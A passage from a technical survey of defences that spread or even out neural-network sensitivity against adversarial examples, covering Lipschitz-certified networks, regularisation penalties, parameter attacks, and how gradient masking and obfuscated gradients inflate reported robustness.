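Hu and colleagues directly train the orthogonal matrix in their network, LipNeXt. Each training step multiplies the matrix by a small rotation, which they compute approximately to save time. The approximation errors add up, so at the end of every epoch they decompose the matrix into $U\Sigma V^T$ and keep only $UV^T$, which resets all singular values to exactly 1. This reset would turn the two-unit layer from the first section, with singular values 3 and 1, into the identity matrix.

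Convolutions are harder to even out. A kernel that averages neighbouring pixels leaves a uniform grey area unchanged but wipes out a fine checkerboard, so it is far more sensitive to the first pattern than to the second. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight of 1 or −1. Such a kernel can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices, instead of using ordinary convolutions.

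### From a margin to a certificate

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and it becomes possible to prove that no attack within a certain L2 budget can change the answer. Suppose such a network gives an image scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for three classes. A perturbation of length $r$ can move this list of scores by a distance of at most $r$. To change the answer, the attacker has to close the gap of 0.4 between the first two scores. The shortest way is to lower the first by 0.2 and raise the second by 0.2, which moves the list by

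$$\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2} = 0.283.$$

So no perturbation shorter than 0.283 can change the answer. For a network with Lipschitz constant $K$, the guaranteed radius is

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,K}.$$

Computing it takes a single pass through the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out, because $K$ is the same for every image. It also makes an adaptive attack unnecessary, since the proof covers every attack within the radius. (It assumes exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate.)

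The usual L2 budgets for such certificates are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The example image narrowly qualifies for a certificate at the second budget but does not qualify at the third. It may still resist all attacks at 0.42, but this is unproven. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate for the budget, so it is a lower bound on accuracy under the best possible attack.

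Equal singular values help keep this bound tight. The previous section showed that the product of the layers' operator norms can greatly overstate the Lipschitz constant when the strong directions of uneven layers don't line up. If the true constant in the example were 1 but the best available bound were 10, the guaranteed radius would shrink from 0.283 to 0.028.

However, the certificate only requires a cap on the singular values, so a layer with singular values of 1 and 0.1 also has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But small singular values shrink the differences between images, which reduces the margin. A difference that shrinks to 0.9 of its length in each of 32 layers reaches the output at about 3% of its original length. Some designs only cap the singular values, and Hu and colleagues note that the layers in these designs still end up nearly orthogonal after training. This suggests that the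 cap is what limits the attacker and that evenness mainly helps to preserve the signal.

### How much accuracy can be certified?

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier networks of this type, including AOL, from 2022, and BRONet, from 2025. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
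| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO layers, with generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

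The models in the last two rows were also trained on images from a diffusion model. These images add far more certified accuracy than the newer design does. At the largest budget, LipNeXt is only 1.3 points ahead of the older layers, though it has more than seven times as many parameters. Without generated images, AOL still has the best result at that budget, but its clean accuracy is at least ten points lower.

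On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters correctly classifies 57.0% of clean images and certifies 41.2% at a budget of 36/255. The best earlier certified accuracy was 37.6% without generated images and 40.7% with them. At a budget of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% before, but its clean accuracy is only 41.0%. LipNeXt loses much more clean accuracy on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. For comparison, DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer with about 22 million parameters, correctly classifies 79.9% of clean ImageNet images.

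These guarantees don't carry over well to other norms. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 0.43, just above the largest budget in the table. An L2 certificate for 108/255 therefore covers L-infinity attacks only up to about 2/255, a quarter of the usual L-infinity budget. The previous section showed that orthogonal layers give no special protection against L-infinity attacks either.

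Randomised smoothing is the other leading way to certify robustness in L2, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). It averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the image and does not need a layer's sensitivity to be even. Its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

### Penalising the condition number

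The condition number $\kappa$ of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. It is 1 when all the singular values are equal, whatever their size. Schotthöfer and colleagues penalise this kind of unevenness without fixing the scale of the layer, so their defence is probably the purest example of spreading applied to singular values.

They compress each weight matrix into a product $USV^T$ so that networks fit on small devices such as drones. Here $S$ is a small $r \times r$ matrix that contains all the non-zero singular values. Compression tends to make the singular values more uneven. In one layer of a VGG-16, they ranged from 0.94 to 1.86 after ordinary training, a condition number of 2.0. After low-rank training, they ranged from 0.82 to 2.78, a condition number of 3.4.

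The penalty is

$$R(S) = \|S^{T}S - \alpha^2 I\|_F, \qquad \alpha^2 = \frac{\|S\|_F^2}{r}.$$

It equals the standard deviation of the squared singular values times $\sqrt{r}$. For singular values of 3 and 1, the squares are 9 and 1, their average $\alpha^2$ is 5, and the penalty is $\sqrt{4^2+4^2} = 5.66$. For two singular values of 5 it is zero. The researchers prove that

$$\kappa(S) \le \exp\!\left(\frac{R(S)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_r^2}\right),$$

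where $\sigma_r$ is the smallest singular value. For 3 and 1 this gives 54.6, although the true condition number is 3. For 1.1 and 0.9 it gives 1.28, close to the true 1.22. The bound therefore means something only for layers that are already quite even. The penalty also has a loophole: halving all the weights cuts it to a quarter without changing the condition number.

The product of the layers' condition numbers limits the relative change in the output for a given relative change in the input. Measuring relative change takes into account that a layer enlarges both the signal and the perturbation. But an attacker has to overcome the margin between the correct class's score and the next highest, which can be small even when the scores are large, so a low condition number doesn't guarantee that a particular image will resist attack.

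The following accuracies are for CIFAR-10 under a version of FGSM with an L2 budget:

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Ordinary, full size | 89.8% | 63.8% | 35.0% |
| VGG-16 | Low-rank | 89.2% | 59.6% | 28.7% |
| VGG-16 | Low-rank, with the penalty | 89.5% | 62.1% | 32.8% |
| VGG-11 | Ordinary, full size | 88.3% | 64.2% | 31.8% |
| VGG-11 | Low-rank | 88.1% | 55.8% | 21.6% |
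| VGG-11 | Low-rank, with the penalty | 88.0% | 63.8% | 30.8% |
| ViT | Ordinary, full size | 95.4% | 63.7% | 32.1% |
| ViT | Low-rank | 95.4% | 61.6% | 30.3% |
| ViT | Low-rank, with the penalty | 94.7% | 69.3% | 38.1% |

For the two VGG networks, the penalty mostly repairs the damage from compression and does not make them more robust than the full-size originals. Only the ViT ends up clearly more robust than its original, but on a set of aerial photographs the compressed ViT stayed well below the full-size network (85.7% compared with 92.2% at a budget of 0.1). This fits Barsbey and colleagues' finding that strong unevenness does harm.

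Another comparison by Schotthöfer and colleagues suggests that evening out a layer's sensitivity does not by itself make a network more robust. It included two published methods that keep the weights orthogonal or nearly so throughout training. Under a different version of FGSM with a budget of 0.006, a VGG-16 trained with these methods had 45.3% and 45.7% accuracy, compared with 53.7% after ordinary training. Clean accuracy was about the same. The figures for the two methods come from an earlier publication, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. LipNeXt's training loss, by contrast, also rewards margins large enough for a chosen radius, which orthogonal weights alone do not provide.

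Schotthöfer and colleagues' main experiments include no PGD or adaptive attacks. They include Mixup, an attack that also rescales the images, but one of the Mixup results is suspicious. At the largest Mixup budget, 0.75, the penalised VGG-16 kept 81.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the full-size network kept 16.1%. But a single FGSM step with a budget of 0.3 reduced the penalised network's accuracy to 32.8%. If the two budgets are at all comparable, Mixup failed to find adversarial images that exist.

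In the black-box test, the researchers made adversarial aerial photographs on the full-size VGG-16 and showed them to the compressed versions. At a budget of 1, accuracy was 84.8% with the penalty and 76.0% without it. Most of the resistance evidently came from compression, which gave the networks different weights from the one under attack, rather than from the penalty.

### Relying evenly on all inputs

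Bender and colleagues observe that a network is less robust if an attacker needs to change fewer inputs, so they want the answer to depend about equally on every pixel. Their method requires a Bayesian network, which stores a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. For each image, the network draws ten sets of weights and averages the ten results. To save computation, only about the last quarter of the layers have random weights.

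For each draw, the researchers compute the gradient of the output with respect to the $D$ input values and scale it to length 1. They call the result $u$. Training adds up to three penalties, with averages and variances taken over the draws:

$$\Omega_M = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \big(\mathbb{E}[u_d]\big)^2, \qquad \Omega_V = \sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(\mathrm{Var}[u_d]-\tfrac{1}{D}\Big)^2, \qquad \Omega_S = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\|u\|_1.$$

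The mean penalty $\Omega_M$ makes the gradients of different draws point in different directions. The variance penalty $\Omega_V$ encourages equal variation in every input. The third penalty favours gradients with a large L1 norm, so that a few inputs don't dominate. Because $u$ has length 1, the square of this norm equals Shirian and colleagues' effective support, applied to the gradient.

Only the last two penalties spread sensitivity across the layer. The mean penalty mostly lowers the total sensitivity, because gradients that point in unrelated directions partly cancel when the network averages its draws. The average of ten such gradients of equal length is about a third as long as each one.

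Bender and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.03. They ran PGD for 40 steps and took the transferred images from a public collection made on other networks.

| VGG-16 version | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.4% | 14.4% | 5.9% | 58.0% |
| Bayesian | 89.1% | 12.9% | 5.6% | 24.5% |
| With the mean penalty | 90.1% | 14.2% | 6.1% | 64.1% |
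| With the mean and L1 penalties | 88.4% | 50.2% | 47.7% | 55.2% |
| With all three | 88.7% | 56.6% | 60.2% | 55.1% |
| With the mean and L1 penalties, plus stored attacked images | 86.3% | 73.1% | 72.3% | 84.8% |

For the last row, the training set also included adversarial images that the researchers had computed once, on an ordinary network. Training with these images but without any penalty gave 57.0% under PGD, so the penalties appear to add about 15 points.

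The L1 penalty produces nearly all of the gain. This is surprising because a more even gradient of the same length should help an attacker with an L-infinity budget, as the previous section showed, and because adversarial training makes gradients less even. The penalty may work in some other way, or the attacks may have failed.

There are several signs of the second. With all three penalties, PGD was less effective than both single-step FGSM and images made for other networks. The paper claims that direct attacks on CIFAR-10 always worked better than transferred ones, but its figures for this network contradict that. The gap was much wider on MNIST, where the network with all three penalties had 95.8% accuracy under PGD and 59.8% on transferred images. The researchers suspect that its gradients had become less useful to the attacker.

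The last network in the table also had nearly the same accuracy at a budget of 0.015 (73.2%) as at 0.07 (73.0%), while the accuracy of an ordinary adversarially trained network fell from 58.3% to 10.3%. A larger budget allows every attack that a smaller one does and more, so a flat curve usually means that the attack has stopped making progress. Bender and colleagues ran no adaptive attack. An obvious one would average the gradient over many more than ten draws.

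### Lowering the sensitivity of hidden units

Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, penalise changes inside the network instead. During training, they add random noise of a fixed L2 length $\rho$ to each image several times and measure how much each unit's output changes. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' sensitivity measure, but uses noise in place of an attack.

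The researchers say that they give more weight to units with larger activations. In their formulas, however, they first divide each unit's change by its average activation and then multiply by the same number, so the weighting cancels. What remains for each image is

$$\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N\rho\, n_l}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n_l}\big|a_i(x+\delta_j)-a_i(x)\big|,$$

where $l$ runs over the layers, $n_l$ is the number of units in a layer, $a_i$ is a unit's output, and $\delta_1$ to $\delta_N$ are the random perturbations.

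This penalty applies to the total change, so it does not spread the change across the units. In the four-unit example, noise changed units A, B, C and D by 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 on average, a total of 1.3. Silencing A, C and D would reduce the total to 0.4 but leave all of the change on unit B. The penalty would be the same if each unit changed by 0.1.

The researchers combine this penalty with an older one, Jacobian regularisation, which penalises large derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. They apply both to a VGG-19 they had already trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under PGD with L2 budgets of 3 and 10, for attacks on the network itself and for adversarial images made on the original network.

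| Penalty | Clean | Direct, 3 | Direct, 10 | Transferred, 3 | Transferred, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 29% | 20% | 29% | 20% |
| Jacobian | 87.6% | 41% | 7% | 80% | 60% |
| Activation sensitivity | 89.0% | 83% | 79% | 32% | 21% |
| Both | 89.0% | 73% | 67% | 53% | 22% |

If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, a budget of 10 is twenty times the usual one, and no other defence in this literature comes close to 79% accuracy at that budget. The 79% is not credible, because images made for a different network lowered the accuracy to 21% at the same budget. The direct attack therefore missed many adversarial images that were within the budget. With only the Jacobian penalty, the direct attack works better than the transferred images, as expected when the attacker can see the network.

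Fidel and colleagues ran two attacks that they call adaptive, both versions of the C&W attack. One restarts up to 400 times from random points near the image, and the other averages the gradient over random points nearby. Neither made much difference, and the researchers conclude that the defence withstands an attacker with full knowledge of it. They also write that transferred attacks don't work against their networks, although the combined defence kept only 22% accuracy in the table above. The researchers had designed the penalty to bring the gradients near the training images close to zero, and an adaptive attack that still relies on those gradients evidently doesn't guarantee a good test.

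### Aligning gradients with features

DeepDefense, which Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, propose, also works layer by layer. It tries to make the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's features point in the same direction as the features themselves. The features $F_i$ are the outputs of layer $i$, written as one long vector. Training minimises

$$L + \sum_i \beta_i\,(1-\cos\theta_i), \qquad \cos\theta_i = \frac{\langle F_i,\, \nabla_{F_i} L\rangle}{\|F_i\|\,\|\nabla_{F_i} L\|},$$

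where $\beta_i$ sets the strength of the penalty for that layer.

The argument is that a perturbation along the feature vector only strengthens or weakens existing features, much like changing the contrast of a photograph, which rarely fools a network. A perturbation at right angles to the features can introduce new ones. When the gradient and features are perfectly aligned, small perturbations at right angles don't change the loss, to a first approximation.

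The penalty does not even out a layer's sensitivity or reduce it. A perfectly aligned gradient is proportional to the units' outputs, so the sensitivity is as uneven as the outputs are. If four units have outputs of 3, 4, 0 and 0, the first two account for all of the sensitivity. The cosine also does not depend on the gradient's length, so the penalty does not limit how fast the loss rises. An L2 attacker can still push along the feature vector, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest when the gradient is aligned with it.

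Alignment also carries over poorly to new images. With the penalty on three layers, the cosine in the third layer was 0.94 on the training images but 0.54 on the test images.

Lin and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They attacked only images that all the networks had classified correctly, so these accuracies all start from 100% and are not comparable with ordinary robust accuracy:

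| Attack | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Penalty on the first layer | Penalty on three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.4% | 53.2% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| PGD | 8.3% | 24.6% | 73.2% | 74.6% |
| AutoPGD | 0.1% | 42.5% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| Targeted AutoPGD | 0.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% | 19.4% |
| Square (black-box) | 8.1% | 27.9% | 54.3% | 57.3% |
| AutoAttack | 86.3% | 87.5% | 86.4% | 86.5% |

The most effective attack on DeepDefense is targeted AutoPGD, which aims for particular wrong classes. DeepDefense does worse than adversarial training under this attack, so its better results under the other attacks overstate its robustness. Its lead under the Square attack, which does not use gradients, is some evidence of a real improvement over ordinary training. Extending the penalty from one layer to three makes little difference, so these results hardly support the idea of blocking a perturbation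 at every layer.

The last row of the table cannot be right. AutoAttack includes targeted AutoPGD, so it should do at least as well as that attack alone. Targeted AutoPGD fooled the ordinary network every time, but the table has the same network classifying 86.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack. Lin and colleagues do not state the attack budget for the table. They mention a slight drop in clean accuracy without giving a number, and they did not run an adaptive attack. In another test, changing a single pixel fooled all the networks about equally often. A defence that had reduced the network's dependence on a few inputs should have done better.

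### When the attacker changes the weights

So far the attacker has changed images. In a parameter attack, the attacker changes the network's stored weights, for example in a model file on a shared server, and the damage affects every image. Changing a few bits can be enough to cause this damage. Suppose a network stores its weights as 8-bit numbers from 0 to 255 that represent values between −1 and 1. Flipping the highest bit of a stored 5 turns it into 133, which changes the weight from −0.96 to 0.04.

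Concentrated sensitivity matters here too, because an attacker who can make only a few changes looks for the weights that matter most. Duan, Bai and Yang (2026) propose a defence called PARDEF in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*. PARDEF scrambles the channels of each layer (keyed channel reparameterisation), stores the weights with an error-correcting code, and averages the network's answers over small random changes to the weights.

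The scrambling replaces a layer's weights $W$ with

$$\tilde W = P\,W\,Q^{-1},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ reorder the output and input channels and multiply them by positive factors. The secret key determines the order and the factors, and the next layer undoes both. As in the earlier examples of rescaled ReLU layers, the defender might multiply the weight into a unit by 4 and divide the weight out of it by 4. So the scrambling costs no accuracy and needs no retraining. (The whole defence lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points, from 92.9%.) For the same reason, it does nothing against adversarial images, since a network with the same answers also has the same input gradients.

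Duan and colleagues tested PARDEF against three existing attacks, which they adapted to the individual parts of the defence and then to all parts jointly. For the ResNet-32, the attacks turned the following shares of correct answers into wrong ones:

| Attack | Budget | No defence | PARDEF, adapted attack | PARDEF, jointly adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flips | 50 bits | 82.3% | 40.1% | 48.1% |
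| Changes to whole channels | 5 channels | 93.4% | 51.0% | 60.5% |
| Small changes to many weights | 8/255 | 20.4% | 5.4% | 9.8% |

The defence helps in every case, but an attacker who alters five channels still makes most of the correct answers wrong. Scrambling seemed to matter most against this attack. In a separate test without adaptation, removing scrambling raised the attack's success rate from 18.4% to 67.6%.

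It is unclear why the scrambling helps so much. Duan and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the scrambled weights and compute gradients on them. Reordering the channels moves each channel's gradient along with it, so an attacker who ranks the channels by gradient finds the same sensitive ones in new places. A layer with 64 channels has more than $10^{89}$ possible orders, but the attacker doesn't need to recover the original one. The scaling factors only move sensitivity from some weights to others. In the example with the factor 4, the incoming weight becomes a quarter as sensitive to a change of fixed size and the outgoing weight four times as sensitive. The tests don't separate reordering from scaling, so they don't show which one produces the gain. Duan and colleagues claim only that the scrambling makes sensitive channels harder to locate, and they concede that an attacker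 may recover rough groups of channels from statistics stored in the network.

Making sensitive channels hard to find is different from making all channels equally sensitive. Suppose that altering one of four channels lowers the network's accuracy by 10 points and altering any of the others lowers it by 1 point. If the defender hides which channel is sensitive, an attacker who picks at random lowers accuracy by 3.25 points on average, but one who finds the sensitive channel still lowers it by 10. If the defender could even out the channels without changing their total of 13, altering any channel would lower accuracy by 3.25 points, and knowing the network would not help the attacker.

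## What is gradient masking, and can evening out a layer produce it?

A defended network masks its gradients when they no longer help an attacker find adversarial inputs that still exist within the budget. Several networks in the previous section probably did this. For example, adversarial images made for other networks fooled the networks of Bender and colleagues and of Fidel and colleagues more often than direct attacks did. Masking makes robust accuracy look too high when it is measured with a gradient-based attack. A spreading defence changes the weights the attacker uses to compute the gradient, so any gain in measured robustness could come from masking.

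### The adversarial inputs remain

The problem can occur even in a classifier with one input, $x$, that computes the score $x - 0.45$ and answers "cat" if the score is positive. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can lower an input of 0.52 to 0.42 and change the answer. If the defender rounds the input to the nearest tenth before computing the score, the clean input becomes 0.5 and the answer is still "cat". Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and FGSM doesn't change the input. But 0.42 rounds to 0.4, which still gives the wrong answer, and an attacker who ignores the rounding and uses the gradient of the original score finds it in one step.

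An attacker can get around masking by taking the gradient from another model, by computing it from another loss, or by using queries instead of gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which introduced the term, demonstrates the first method with an attacker who sees only the labels the target returns. The attacker labels about a hundred images by querying the target and trains a substitute network on them. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradients to choose new inputs to query, and after a few rounds runs FGSM on the substitute. With 800 queries and a budget of 0.3, this fooled an MNIST classifier hosted by Amazon on 87.4% of images, or 96.2% when the substitute was a simpler logistic regression model. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) describes a similar attack for an attacker who can also see the raw class scores.

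The researchers also used substitutes to test networks that they had trained on FGSM images. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

| Training budget | Attack budget | FGSM on the network itself | FGSM images from the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.3% | 71.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 10.3% |

The network trained with the smaller budget was much less robust than it appeared under the direct attack. The researchers conclude that making a network robust only very close to the training images is a form of gradient masking, because it flattens the loss there without removing the adversarial inputs further away. But the direct attack took only a single step, and PGD would probably have found some of the inputs it missed.

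### Defensive distillation

*Practical Black-Box Attacks* counted defensive distillation among the two most successful defences of its time, the other being adversarial training. It changes the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw class scores into probabilities. Researchers call these raw scores logits. For logits $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ and a temperature $T$, the probability of class $i$ is

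$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Networks normally use $T=1$. Logits of 5 and 0 then give the first class a probability of 99.3%, but at $T=100$ they give it only 51.2%. The defence works as follows:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record its probabilities for every training image, for instance 80% for a seven and 20% for a one.
3. Train a second network of the same size on these probabilities, at the same temperature.
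4. Classify new images with the second network at a temperature of 1.

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported that defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on another. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also worked against FGSM.

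The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained why the attacks had failed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. To be confident at a temperature of 100, the distilled network needs logits about 100 times larger than usual. They found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. At a temperature of 1, logits this large push the probability of one class to almost exactly 1 and the others to almost exactly 0. Most of the gradients then round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

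The remedy is to divide the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradient. With this and two smaller changes to the original attack, Carlini and Wagner could make the network classify 96.4% of MNIST digits as a class of their choice, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded for 86% of digits and needed to change 45 pixels. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

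Carlini and Wagner followed this up with a stronger attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which is the C&W attack of the earlier sections. It avoids the softmax altogether. For a target class $t$, it looks for a small perturbation that minimises

$$\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

This falls as the target's logit rises towards the highest of the others. With $\kappa=0$, the attack's condition is met once the two are equal, while a larger $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target's logit is higher by $\kappa$.

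The new attack succeeded on every image they tried, on both distilled and ordinary networks. They conclude that distillation adds almost nothing, which is a bit too strong for CIFAR-10, where it raised the average L2 length of the perturbation from 0.33 to 0.60. (On MNIST the length rose from 1.76 to 2.2.) They show more convincingly that raising the temperature weakened the older attack without making the network more robust. As the temperature went from 1 to 5 to 100, the older attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 91% to 24% to 0.5%, but the distance to the nearest adversarial image the new attack could find was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

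Adversarial images also transferred from an ordinary network to a distilled one. Nearly all of them transferred when the attacker set $\kappa$ to 40, while transfer between two ordinary networks reached that level with $\kappa$ at 20.

Dividing the logits by the temperature restores the gradient, but FGSM still fails on the distilled network, and Carlini and Wagner write that they cannot explain why. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so the gradient's size should not matter once it is no longer zero. *Practical Black-Box Attacks* reports that FGSM images made on a substitute network fooled distilled networks at every temperature. The paper's researchers suspect that distillation flattens the loss near the training images, so large logits may not have been the only cause of the masking.

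### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Distillation masks gradients as a by-product of training. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design inevitably masks gradients, and distinguish three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step that is numerically unstable or has no useful derivative. The rounding in the first example shatters the gradient. An attacker can counter this with backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the network unchanged to compute its output but replaces that step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. For rounding, this function can simply return its input. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations.

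Stochastic gradients arise when the defence makes random choices for every image. A gradient computed for one random choice can be useless for the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradients from many random choices. This works because the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients over all possible choices, and a large enough sample comes close to that average.

Vanishing and exploding gradients are typical of defences that process an image in a long loop, such as a search for a similar but more natural-looking image. Computing a gradient through the loop is like computing it through an extremely deep network, and the result can shrink towards zero or become extremely large. The attacker can avoid the loop by reparameterisation. If the defence replaces an image $x$ with $g(x)$, the attacker looks for a smooth function $h$ whose outputs the defence does not change,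 so that $g(h(u)) = h(u)$ for every $u$. The attacker can then search over $u$ without computing a gradient through $g$.

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They chose nine that claimed to resist white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. For four of the broken defences, the accuracies were as follows:

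| Defence | What it does to the image | Dataset | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses it or rebuilds it from patches of clean images | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes its size and position at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
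| PixelDefend | Replaces it with a more probable image nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The paper that introduced random resizing had dismissed an attack that averages over many more random choices as computationally impossible. A method for detecting adversarial images, which was not proposed as a defence, was left with 5% accuracy under attack.

Defense-GAN was only partly broken. It replaces a digit with the closest image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues used reparameterisation to find adversarial digits among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version searches imperfectly and alters these digits, so this attack fails. A second attack, which approximated the gradient, lowered accuracy to 55%. The remaining robustness came from the imperfect search, not from the principle behind the defence.

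The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. One of them, Mądry and colleagues' method, kept 47% accuracy at the usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10.

Masking can also spoil adversarial training. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was reported to have 80% robust accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The combined network had trained on images from a weak attack, so it never learned to handle a strong one. A spreading defence that masks gradients could do similar damage when added to adversarial training.

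### Random pruning and winner-take-all layers

Stochastic activation pruning is one of the seven. For every image, it randomly sets some unit outputs in each layer to zero, with a probability that depends on the size of the output, and scales up the others to compensate. This prevents an attacker from relying on any particular unit, which is close to the aim of a spreading defence.

The defence was tested only against a single gradient step computed from one random draw. An invented example shows why this test is too weak. Suppose raising one pixel changes the loss by +3 through one unit and by −2 through another, so the true gradient is +1. Each unit stays on with a probability of one half, and its output is doubled if it does.

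| Units that stay on | Gradient in this draw |
|---|---|
| Both | +2 |
| First only | +6 |
| Second only | −4 |
| Neither | 0 |

A single draw has the right sign only half the time. The average of ten draws has the right sign about 78% of the time, and an iterative attack makes new draws at every step, so the remaining errors tend to cancel out. Athalye and colleagues also averaged ten draws per step, and fixed a second problem, a division by near-zero numbers that made the gradients explode. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Accuracy at the larger budget was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the network got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

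K-winners-take-all uses no randomness. It replaces the ReLU with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest outputs in a layer and sets the others to zero. Suppose four units have sums of 3.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.5, and $k$ is 2. The layer's output is (3.0, 2.1, 0, 0). If the attacker raises the third sum by 0.2, it overtakes the second, and the output jumps to (3.0, 0, 2.2, 0). The gradient at the clean image doesn't reflect this jump, because raising the third sum by less than 0.1 doesn't change the output. Like rounding, the rule shatters the gradient, and the jumps can help an attacker who finds them. Such an attacker could compute the gradient as if the layer had an ordinary ReLU, or sample many points near the image and estimate how the loss changes on average.

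Both methods change what a layer does with its outputs while the network is running. A spreading defence like the one Pravin and co-authors propose changes the weights once and leaves the layer as smooth as before.

### When one half of the loss misleads the attack

A network can also mislead an attack if its gradients are smooth, fixed and of normal size. Jiang, Weng and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, study attacks that maximise the margin loss,

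$$z_{\max} - z_y,$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{\max}$ the highest of the others. The attack can raise $z_{\max}$ or lower $z_y$. If the two goals require opposite changes to the image, the term with the larger gradient decides the direction, even if it leads nowhere.

In a simple example, an attacker can move an input $x$ from 0 to anywhere between −2 and 2. At zero, the correct class has a logit of 3 and the other class has 1. Near zero, the correct logit falls quickly as $x$ increases, while the other rises slowly as $x$ decreases. An attack that follows the gradient therefore moves to +2, where the logits might be 2.2 and 0.5 and the answer is still correct. At −2 they might be 3.2 and 4.0, so the attack would have succeeded there.

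The researchers measure the problem with a gradient imbalance ratio. They take the input values where the gradients of the two terms have opposite signs and group them by which term is stronger. They then add up the absolute gradients of the margin loss in each group and divide the larger sum by the smaller. Suppose the gradient of $z_{\max}$ for three pixels is (1, 2, 1) and that of $-z_y$ is (−4, −1, 2). The signs are opposite for the first two pixels. The combined gradient is −3 for the first, where $-z_y$ is stronger, and +1 for the second, where $z_{\max}$ is stronger, so the ratio is 3.

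Their margin decomposition attack pursues one term at a time before it combines them. In the later version of the paper, each run has 100 steps:

1. Start from the image plus random noise within the budget.
2. For the first 20 steps, only raise $z_{\max}$. In every second run, only lower $z_y$ instead.
3. For the other 80 steps, maximise the full margin loss.
4. Keep the best image from all the runs.

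In the first version, Jiang and colleagues tested 12 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. For six of them, robust accuracy was at least 9 points lower than under PGD. The later version covers 17 networks and measures the drop from the best of four older attacks, PGD among them. The drop was more than 2 points for six networks, which are listed below together with standard adversarial training:

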